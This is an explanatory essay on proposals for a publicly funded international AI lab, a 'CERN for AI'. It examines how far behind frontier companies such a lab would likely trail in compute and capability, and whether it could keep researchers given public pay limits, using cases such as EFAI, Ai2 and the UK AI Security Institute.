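# What a public international AI lab loses by trailing the frontier

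## What would a public international AI lab be, and what does trailing the frontier mean?

A public international AI lab is a research and development organisation that several states fund and govern together to work on advanced AI. Most proposals for one use the label "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dates his first call for such a body to 2017, and *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) still treated the idea as his cause alone. Interest then grew quickly. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by 2023 the governance researchers Maas and Villalobos had mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions of seven types, one of which was joint research.

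European states founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, 23 member states pay for CERN's machines, above all the Large Hadron Collider, and each has one vote on the governing council. Training the strongest AI models has become similarly expensive, which is the main appeal of comparing a joint AI lab to CERN. But CERN never had to keep pace with a business, because no company was building a rival collider. A joint AI lab would start well behind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

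### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The term "public international AI lab" covers institutions with little in common. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five organisational concepts and proposes to judge each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for assessing the pressure on a venture from rivals, new entrants, suppliers, buyers and substitutes. The tool suits the question because a public lab would have to buy its chips from a few suppliers, and its users could use a company's model instead.

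*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts the proposals by technical objective. A joint centre could supply computing resources to any large AI project, train frontier models with safety and shared benefit as the aim, build AI for public goods such as clean energy and medical research, or concentrate on understanding and controlling how AI systems behave. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, found a similar spread among 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. Its count is cited here second-hand, from a comment on the LessWrong forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*. The commenter says the comment was drafted with an AI model.

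How much a lab loses by being behind depends on which of these it is. Shared computing is the easiest case. Science|Business has reported on two plans for it. European science advisers have backed EDIRAS, a distributed facility for AI in science that would take in existing AI centres and add new ones. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist and long-standing advocate of a CERN for AI, wants a single new site with supercomputers for AI alone. Under either plan, a climate scientist who needs processors loses little if OpenAI has a better model.

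A public alternative to the commercial labs loses more by trailing, because people have to prefer its models or at least find them good enough. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes an international lab with public and private partners, modeled on Airbus, which European governments put together when no single European company could compete with Boeing. Airbus began well behind Boeing and later overtook it, so the precedent supports a lab that trails only for a while. The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, a researchers' network, has stricter criteria for using the CERN name. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, these include an international treaty and purely public funding, so a public-private consortium would not qualify.

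The most demanding version is a joint lab that builds frontier models itself. *CERN for AI Final Report*, from the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes a lab with trustworthy AI as its core mission and enough computing power to compete with the leading companies, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, goes further and proposes merging the existing frontier efforts into one secure project, which would leave the public lab with no one to trail if the merger were complete.

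That leaves the safety institute, which would study and test models that others build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes building models from studying them more clearly than most. Its proposed "Frontier AI Collaborative" would spread access to cutting-edge systems, especially in societies that private developers serve badly. The Collaborative might develop models itself, but because of the expense it could also contract for them, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk purchases from drug companies. The proposed "AI Safety Project" would gather leading researchers, give them computing power and engineers, and obtain access to advanced models through agreements with AI companies. Ho and colleagues model the Safety Project on CERN and the fusion experiment ITER, even though it would not need to train a frontier model.

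The two bodies would face different problems. The Collaborative would find it hard to share powerful general-purpose systems widely without also spreading dangerous ones. The Safety Project might never get adequate access to companies' models, because outsiders who can examine a model closely can also copy it. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build these models. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI when they wrote this, so they knew how safety research is done, but their employers had an interest in keeping it in-house.

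### Compute, weights and release

A lab's distance from the frontier depends heavily on training compute, the total calculation used to produce a model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well on its data, and more calculation on more data has so far tended to produce more capable models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accordingly identifies the training runs that could create frontier systems as those larger than any that developers have yet carried out. Size is an imperfect guide, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. It is safer to define the frontier as the level of the most capable AI systems in existence, including those that their developers have not released.

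When training ends, the lab owns the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, train it further and study its internal workings. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own machines and sells access to the model's answers, so it can change the terms or cut off a customer.

A lab's lag is the time between a frontier developer reaching a level of capability and that lab reaching it. It is hard to measure because developers can use a model before releasing it, and outsiders usually see only the release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research until June and only then sells access to it. A public lab that matches the model in December is six months behind the market but eleven months behind the frontier.

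### Why build a model rather than borrow one?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the fullest case for a joint frontier lab. It is written for middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers". These states have substantial AI talent, data and computing, but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. The memo argues that they can produce frontier models in partnership, and that they need such a partnership to protect their sovereignty, democratic values, economies and security.

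The feasibility argument rests on sharing the cost of training a model, which is the same whether a million people use the result or a billion. Ten countries that train a frontier model together pay that cost once instead of ten times. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own. Pooling would not bring parity. According to the memo, the US had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Abecassis and colleagues look to pooled talent and data, and to bets on new methods, to make up some of the difference.

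They think the middle powers need the attempt because the alternatives are bad. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems becomes dependent on them, and the supplying country can withhold the best models, copy sensitive data or set unfavourable terms. A state that holds back to avoid this grows weaker than the states that do not. The memo compares four ways of getting frontier AI, in a table that its authors adapted from Public AI's proposal and that reads, in shortened form:

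| Route | Capability | Sovereignty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | Competitive, but several months behind | Provider can restrict or deny service | Low at first, with continuing dependency |
| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months behind closed models | Some foreign dependency remains | Low |
| Back national champions | Behind, with fragmented efforts | Partial; may require foreign owners | High for each country, with duplication |
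| Join a multinational partnership | Frontier within reach | Collective control, guaranteed access | Shared |

The comparison is biased toward the last row. The first three routes exist and have known defects, while the ratings for the fourth assume the success of a lab that nobody has built. A partnership that ended up a year behind the frontier would still give its members control, but its model would be less capable than a closed model they could subscribe to.

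Abecassis and colleagues concede that borrowing may be adequate for many commercial uses, and that some open models had come within three months of closed ones in certain capabilities, a shorter gap than the one in their own table. But they give four reasons not to rely on borrowing.

- Legal access is insecure. Providers can withdraw closed models, and licences limit open ones: Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military applications.
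- As open-weight models approach the level at which they could do serious harm, security agencies in the leading states will press developers not to release them, and the gap will widen.
- High training costs and low serving costs favour a few large winners, whose advantages grow.
- "Fast-following", or replicating each advance soon after it appears, becomes dearer over time. The leaders reinvest what they earn, weaker models hold back the follower's whole economy, and the follower has to go on subsidising its own capacity. If AI systems come to match the best AI researchers, the leaders may pull away faster still.

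The licensing point is weaker for open models than for closed ones, since a downloaded copy keeps working regardless of the licence terms. The point about security agencies is a forecast, though a plausible one. The last two points create a problem for the proposal itself. If following becomes steadily more expensive and the leaders' advantages compound, a multinational lab that fails to reach the frontier is one more subsidised follower.

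The memo gives mixed answers on whether that would matter. It says the partnership "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence", and it lists side benefits the money would buy in any case, including returning researchers, good datasets and better technical capacity in government. But it also says that only frontier-competitive capabilities would make members less vulnerable to dependency and weakness, the two problems it sets out to solve. By the memo's reasoning, then, a lab close behind the leaders might keep most of its value, while one far behind would keep only the side benefits.

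### Unable to keep up, or unwilling

Some labs would trail the frontier because they lack the chips, people or speed to keep up. Others might trail on purpose, because their mission calls for something other than the largest possible model. A rough test is what the lab would do with twice the money. A lab that would start a bigger training run has been failing to keep up, while one that would hire more people to study existing systems has chosen to trail.

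Chatham House describes a lab that trails by choice. It expects that an institute devoted to safer systems and public goods would be unlikely to control the most capable models, because advancing capabilities would not be its main work. The disadvantages it foresees would affect a trailing lab whether or not it chose to trail. The institute would depend on companies for information about their systems, it would learn of safety problems late, and being "behind the curve" might deter some researchers. Founders who choose to trail know about these disadvantages from the start and can plan for them, for instance by negotiating access to private models before they hire anyone.

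### The argument against a lab that trails

Critics seldom set out the whole case in one place, so the version below combines concerns raised by Chatham House, Ho and colleagues, and the LessWrong post.

1. A public international AI lab will trail the frontier by enough to matter.
2. Trailing will cost it researchers, first-hand knowledge of the strongest systems and standing in setting norms.
3. Private developers will carry on at the frontier regardless.
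4. So the lab will do little about the risk that frontier systems pose.

The size of the lag in premise 1 is an empirical question, and the relevant evidence includes budgets, chip supplies and the record of other followers. Whether the lag is "enough to matter" depends on what the lab is for. A six-month lag could ruin a lab that has promised its members parity with OpenAI but make little difference to one that designs safety tests.

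Premise 2 combines three empirical claims, and some could be true while others are false. Researchers might stay for the mission even if the models are weaker. A lab that cannot build the strongest systems might still learn about them through pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. The standing to set norms might come from law or market size and depend little on engineering.

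Premise 3 is a prediction about companies and governments, and a treaty could make it false. Some proposals would do this. For example, *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* proposes pairing a single international lab with a global moratorium on large training runs elsewhere.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further step, because private developers who carry on building might still adopt a public lab's safety methods or answer to regulators whom the lab had trained. The LessWrong post offers one possible step. Its author thinks that a new catch-up lab "probably would not do much for safety" because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. On that view the lag hardly matters, since a public lab level with the best company would have no power of enforcement either. Someone who thinks research is the bottleneck can accept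 every fact about the lag and still want the lab. The conclusion could also be true without giving governments a reason to stop, if they want a lab mainly for sovereignty or for cheap access in poorer countries.

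## How far behind would such a lab be, and would the gap grow?

No group of states has yet trained a frontier model together, so nobody can directly measure how far behind a public international AI lab would be. The lag can be estimated from budgets and chip supplies, or from the record of others that have trailed the frontier. Both methods suggest a lag of a year or more for the kind of lab that governments have so far agreed to fund, and at least several months for a much better-funded one.

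### The price of keeping up

The clearest price for a public frontier lab comes from the International Center for Future Generations (now the Centre for Future Generations), a think tank that proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years, mainly on computing. *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, an op-ed by two of its researchers, Reddel and Pataki, compares the sum to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. Their *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated in 2024 that a lab would need some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. That was about ten times what the EU planned to invest in its "AI Factories", the computing centres it is setting up for researchers and start-ups.

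Abecassis and colleagues project how much the leading labs will spend. They use the cost of xAI's Grok models as their 2025 starting point and assume that past growth rates continue, at 2.4 times a year for the most expensive training run and 1.9 times a year for the most expensive computing cluster.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
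| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

If these projections are right, CFG's budget is large enough. A lab that bought the leading cluster of 2027 and paid for that year's leading run would spend less than $14 billion, which leaves money for staff, experiments and failed runs. But the projections may be far too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected single runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, and that the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner expected clusters costing hundreds of billions by 2028. One such cluster would cost several times CFG's whole budget. They also repeat a warning from Epoch AI, the research group whose data they use, that the method behind the figures has significant limitations.

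The same memo cites forecasts that US companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than twenty times the proposed lab's annual budget. This comparison somewhat overstates the lab's disadvantage, because the total covers several companies and much of the hardware serves customers. A public lab that did not have to serve a billion users could put a larger share of its chips into research.

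The lab would still start with very few chips. According to the memo, in October 2025 the US had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less computing power than the single Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about the near future, because the EU plans five "Gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. These would make a big difference if they opened on time and a joint lab could reserve a large part of them. Both are uncertain, and so is the supply of chips, most of which US companies sell.

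### What Europe has started

The EU's most direct attempt at a frontier model is the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition the European Commission opened in February 2026 to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered the winner up to 2.5 per cent of its total computing capacity for one year. In June, the Commission named EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, the winner and promised an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

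The prize is small relative to that promise. JUPITER, EuroHPC's supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and 2.5 per cent of them is 600. Even if EuroHPC had owned every chip that the memo counted in the G7 outside the US, the winner's share would have been about 2,000. Domyn's own hardware exceeds that. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that it has a cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

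Multiplying a model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) it trains on, and then by six, gives a rough estimate of its training compute. In late October, 葉 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese news article *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* that EUROPA was planned to have about 500 billion parameters and to be released in 2027, and that Domyn had trained a much smaller model on 13 trillion tokens. If EUROPA used the same amount of data, its training would take about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, and by September 2024 the threshold for the largest runs stood at 10²⁶. EUROPA would then have about twice the training compute of GPT-4, some four years after GPT-4's release.

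EUROPA could still be less than four years behind, because developers have learned to get much more out of the same compute since 2023, and Domyn can use what they have published. The consortium might also train on more data, which would raise the figure. A "mixture of experts" design, which EuroHPC JU suggests, would lower it, because such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the calculation shows that having 400 billion parameters is a poor test of whether a model is at the frontier.

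The project closest to a public international AI lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory under a consortium of the member states. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the US chipmaker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of this over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering a further contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year.

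A hundred million GPU-hours is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously for a year. CFG's 200,000 superchips contain two processors each, so EFAI would have roughly one thirty-fifth of the number that Reddel and Pataki thought necessary for 2026. According to Libnanews, the launch document leaves open which sites will supply the hours, so it is also unclear whether EFAI could use its processors together. Processors scattered over several countries are much less useful for one large training run than the same number in one building.

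EFAI is probably the "European Frontier AI Initiative" under a new name, since the earlier plan had the same non-profit form, French and German backing and similar research interests. In *Frontier AI initiative*, CFG expected that project to launch in the first quarter of 2026. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its funders had not yet agreed on its funding, location or leadership. EFAI still had no director when it launched in December, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the start of operations. If the cost of a leading training run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, a fixed budget covers only about 40 per cent as much of one after a year's delay. CFG estimates that frontier development costs grow faster, by a factor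 of 3.5 a year, in which case the budget would cover less than 30 per cent as much.

Germany has a separate scheme, run by SPRIND, its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation. SPRIND (2026) chose ten teams from five countries in July to share €125 million. Each team receives up to €3 million, then a jury selects up to six for another €8 million each and up to three for a final €15.5 million each. The winners will be private companies, and SPRIND will help each of them raise €1 billion in autumn 2028. This is a tiny public contribution to frontier AI. SPRIND points out that AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London had each just raised over a billion dollars from investors, several times the competition's whole budget.

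SPRIND has a good answer to the complaint about scale, because it does not intend to follow the leaders. Its *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) rejects "entering the current LLM race", the race to build large language models such as GPT-4. Applicants had to propose a tenfold improvement in something essential, such as data efficiency or energy use. EFAI similarly plans to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for science. A lag in months is partly the wrong measure for these two projects. If their research succeeds, they may lead in a field that the large companies have neglected, but if it fails, Europe will be further behind in language models than if it had spent the money on copying existing ones.

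### How far behind are other followers?

Developers of open-weight models offer the best comparison, because they also follow the leading closed models and anyone can test what they release. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of open models at more than six months in general and three months in certain capabilities. These figures are compatible, since a follower can concentrate on an area like mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and remain further behind elsewhere.

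A new public lab should expect to do worse than this. The best open-weight developers are companies such as DeepSeek, which have experienced teams and working clusters and have already built several generations of models. The public lab could save time by further training an open-weight model, but it would inherit that model's lag and add the time its own work took, unless the extra training made up the difference.

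These comparisons also use public release dates, so they miss the time before release, which matters more when companies keep their best systems for selected customers. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable as a more limited public version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had shared with chosen governments and institutions. A public lab that matched Fable would look level with Anthropic in a ranking of public models while still trailing Mythos. A careful public lab would also hold its models back for testing, which creates a smaller error in the other direction because the lab would reach a given level before its own release date. The two delays cancel out only if they are equally long, and a commercial leader that uses its unreleased model for research gains from the wait in a way that a follower with a weaker model does not.

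### What a lag of some months means

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how fast the frontier moves. One way to convert it into a gap in capability is to use the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon at the frontier doubles every *d* months, a lab that is *L* months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2 to the power *L/d*. With a doubling time of four months, a 12-month lag is three doublings, so the lab's horizon is one-eighth as long as the frontier's.

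The conversion is simpler with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. If the frontier score rises by 15 points a year, a lab that is a year behind is 15 points behind. The table applies both rates to three lags and adds a slower doubling time of seven months for comparison. The third column assumes the frontier model has a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days.

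| Lag | Tasks shorter by (4-month doubling) | Horizon if the frontier is at 16 hours | Tasks shorter by (7-month doubling) | ECI points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours | 1.8 times | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 2 hours | 3.3 times | 15 |
| 24 months | 64 times | 15 minutes | 10.8 times | 30 |

A lab two years behind therefore has a much less capable model than a lab one year behind. At the faster rate, the model that is one year behind can complete a two-hour programming job about half the time, while the model that is two years behind can do the same only for a 15-minute job. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed pace. With a seven-month doubling time, a two-year lag reduces the length of job a model can manage by a factor of 11 instead of 64.

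Both measures have serious limits. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a lawyer or a nurse for two hours. The horizon is also set at a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low for most uses. Measuring it requires tasks longer than the best models can complete, and these are expensive to make, so the estimates are least reliable at the frontier, where they matter most for calculating lag. The ECI does not depend on one kind of task, but its points have no practical meaning of their own. A 15-point deficit might make no difference to a translation service but rule out a model for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest one.

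### Would the gap grow?

A lab can keep its lag constant and still fall further behind in capability. Suppose it stays 12 months behind while the doubling time for the length of tasks that frontier models can complete falls from four months to two. The tasks its own models can complete would go from one-eighth as long as the leader's to one sixty-fourth. To stay at one-eighth, the lab would have to cut its lag to six months while the leaders were speeding up.

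AI research by AI systems is the most important reason to expect such an acceleration. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. The leader uses its newest model, often before anyone outside can, while a follower uses its own weaker model or whatever the leaders sell. If better models speed up research, the leader's current advantage helps it gain the next one, which is why Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen further once AI systems rival the best human researchers. The need for chips to run large tests of new ideas limits this effect, but it would slow a public lab more than the leaders, since the lab has fewer chips. Access to released models would help the lab's researchers in their own work. As long as the leaders keep selling, the lab's tools will trail the leaders' only by the delay between internal use and release.

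Frontier companies may not keep selling to everyone. Winter-Levy uses "frontier premium" to mean the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives, and gives several reasons it might grow. National security agencies could limit the distribution of models with strong military or cyber capabilities, as the US government briefly did in June 2026 when it cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Companies could also learn to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a follower to catch up, and it requires querying the leader's model.

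Compute concentration also widens the gap, but more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment expects the gigawatt-scale data centres planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry leaders built years earlier. A public lab that had to wait for those sites would start each new generation of models with the kind of hardware the leaders had years before.

Copying, however, gets cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close to frontier performance while spending less, through better model designs and a narrower focus. A follower also avoids paying for many failed attempts because it already knows what is possible. These savings are compatible with the memo's claim that following gets more expensive over time, because that claim is about keeping up with a moving frontier. Reaching a fixed level, such as that of GPT-4, costs less every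 year, but staying six months behind the frontier costs more as the leaders spend more. A public lab that needs a good model for hospitals or tax offices can therefore save money by waiting, while one that has promised its members near-parity will have to keep spending more.

Pauses by the leaders, such as those at OpenAI in 2026, would narrow the gap only by about as long as they last, and only if the public lab kept working during them. A pause of a few weeks would make little difference to a lab a year behind. A long halt at every leading developer would matter a great deal, but no public lab can set its budget on the assumption that one will happen.

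A lab with a fixed public budget is more likely to fall further behind than to hold its place. This judgement mainly assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the same assumption and concedes that its proposals would be much less compelling if more compute stopped bringing reliable gains or if algorithms improved greatly. EFAI and SPRIND are in effect betting that the assumption will fail. Even if they are right, they might not stay ahead for long, since a leading company could take a method that EFAI had published and run it on many times more chips.

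## Would its researchers leave for private labs?

A leading company could also hire the people who invented the method. Researchers might leave a public international AI lab for better pay, which at a company often includes shares. They might also leave for more computing power to test their ideas, or to work on the strongest systems. Governments could match the pay and still lose people for the other two reasons, which usually become stronger as a lab falls further behind.

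How much computing power each researcher gets depends on the size of the staff as well as the number of chips. Suppose the lab CFG proposed employed 500 researchers. Its 200,000 superchips, with two processors each, would provide 800 processors per researcher. With the same number of staff, EFAI would have about 23 per researcher from the 11,400 or so processors it may receive. It could match CFG's ratio only with a staff of 14. These averages are crude, because one large training run can occupy most of a lab's chips for months, but they suggest that a lab with few chips should stay small if it wants to keep ambitious people.

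### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) recently lost many of its model builders to a company. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started this Seattle non-profit in 2014, and it had about 200 staff in early 2026. Its flagship is OLMo, a language model that Ai2 publishes in full, including the weights, training data and code.

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to research large-scale AI at the frontier, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing. When GeekWire asked why Farhadi could not do this at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board also had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donated money.

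The costs support Hilf's explanation. Ai2 has a five-year, $152 million initiative to build open models for science, backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, so the full $152 million would pay for about a seventh of that run.

Later in March, Microsoft hired Farhadi and Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. It also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that handle images as well as text. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Ten people are about 5 per cent of Ai2's staff, and a spokesperson called this "a small number of departures". The loss was greater than the headcount suggests, because those who left included many of the people who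 knew best how to train Ai2's main model.

The Ai2 group all joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which was also behind the frontier. When Microsoft formed the team in November 2025, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described it as a sign that the company meant to catch up in the race to build advanced AI. By August 2026, Farhadi was leading the team (Foley, *Microsoft 2.5*, 2026). Microsoft had far more computing power than Ai2, which suggests that the group cared more about having the means to build a very strong model than about joining a company that already had one. The evidence is imperfect, since Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI may also have brought them closer to the strongest systems than they had been at Ai2.

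A change in funding could instead explain the departures. Ai2 now depends mainly on the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund preferred applied AI to costly frontier models and was replacing Ai2's general annual budget with funding for individual proposals. A researcher who wanted to build language models might have left because of this even if Ai2 had kept up with OpenAI. The fund disputed the implication, saying that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that it was still developing its own strategy.

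The two explanations are hard to separate, because a funder may lose interest in large models when competing on them becomes too expensive. Ai2 also had no frontier model in 2023, when Farhadi left Apple to run it, so being behind did not stop it from recruiting him. By 2026, though, competing had become more expensive, and the funder was probably less willing to pay for it.

Leaving was also unusually easy, because Microsoft is based near Seattle and Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington. A researcher at a lab in Germany or Poland might have to move to another country to make a similar change, although frontier developers have offices in Europe too.

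Ai2 survived the departures. Noah Smith, who leads the $152 million initiative, stayed. Ai2 presented new work on open language models at a research conference in October and began another series of open releases on 30 November. A respected non-commercial lab can therefore lose the core of its main model team within a few months and carry on. But Ai2 is one philanthropic institute in one American city, and one example doesn't establish how often public labs lose people or how many would have stayed for more chips. A lab with a treaty and a ten-year budget might keep staff better than Ai2 did, because a single funder could not change its direction so quickly.

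### Would governments be able to pay enough?

Salaries would be a small part of the cost of a lab that trained frontier models. If the lab employed 500 researchers at €1 million a year each, they would cost €0.5 billion, or about 5 per cent of CFG's proposed budget of roughly €10–12 billion a year. Both the number of researchers and their pay are assumptions, chosen to show how much salaries matter. At €3 million each, the payroll would take about 13 to 15 per cent of the budget, which would still leave most of it for computing.

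EFAI would have much less money. If its first phase of about €1 billion lasted five years, it would have €200 million a year, and paying the same 500 researchers €1 million each would cost two and a half times that. Even 50 of them would take a quarter of the annual budget. Some of the €1 billion will also come as computing time and engineering help, which EFAI cannot use to pay salaries. A lack of money could therefore limit pay at a lab like EFAI, but probably not at the kind CFG wants.

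For a lab as rich as CFG's, rules on public pay are the more likely obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but does not build them, is a useful example because it publishes its pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 job advertisement for researchers and engineers, gives these annual amounts:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
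|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to a pension, which is worth about £21,600 a year at the top of the pay range. The technical allowance makes up nearly half of the top package. It exists because these posts fall outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and technical staff, so the UK has already made a large exception for AI researchers. But the exception has a ceiling, and *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a 2025 advertisement copied by IT Jobs Watch, gives the same top total of £145,000, with a lower base and a larger allowance. By 2026, AISI had raised the base and cut the allowance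 by the same amount.

The €1 million in the payroll example is about six times AISI's maximum salary. AISI could afford to pay its technical staff more, but not that much. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. A hundred people at the top band would cost £14.5 million before pensions, or 22 per cent of the budget, while a hundred at six times the top band would cost more than the whole budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026, which can pay for more people but does not raise the pay scale.

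AISI already pays well by the standards of British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in fundamental research at £96,000 to £115,000 and research associate posts at roughly £45,500 to £51,500. A minister who wanted to pay AI researchers €1 million would have to defend salaries more than fifteen times those of research associates at another public body. The politics would be harder for an international lab because several governments would have to agree, but its founders could make them easier by writing a separate pay scale before anyone joined. That would be better than negotiating exceptions after people begin to leave.

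A public lab would find equity harder to match than salary. A company can pay researchers partly in its own shares. Suppose it grants someone shares worth €2 million over four years. That adds €500,000 a year to their pay at first, but €1.5 million a year if the company triples in value. A public lab has no shares to give. It could match the €500,000 in cash, but it could not offer the chance of a threefold gain without promising to pay large sums later, and some researchers would join the company for that chance.

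Letting researchers own shares is a partial solution. SPRIND's competition funds teams that will become private companies, so those teams can offer shares from the start. A public lab could also let its researchers start companies based on their work. Farhadi co-founded one such company, Xnor.ai, at Ai2, and Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He then led machine learning work at Apple before returning to run Ai2. Spin-outs can make a public lab more attractive to join, partly because they give researchers a profitable way to leave.

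### Why people join AISI anyway

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has hired from frontier developers despite its pay. According to the institute, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer, and the government made her vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express.

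AISI's researchers probably could have earned more elsewhere, so AISI must offer them something besides pay. In its job advertisement, it promises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, influence on government and freedom from "product pressure". The early access is especially important for a comparison with a public lab that builds models, because it lets AISI's researchers work on some of the strongest systems even though AISI has never trained one. A public lab that trailed the frontier and had no such access would give its researchers weaker systems to study than private labs would, and probably lower pay. Companies can also withdraw early access, so a government cannot guarantee it.

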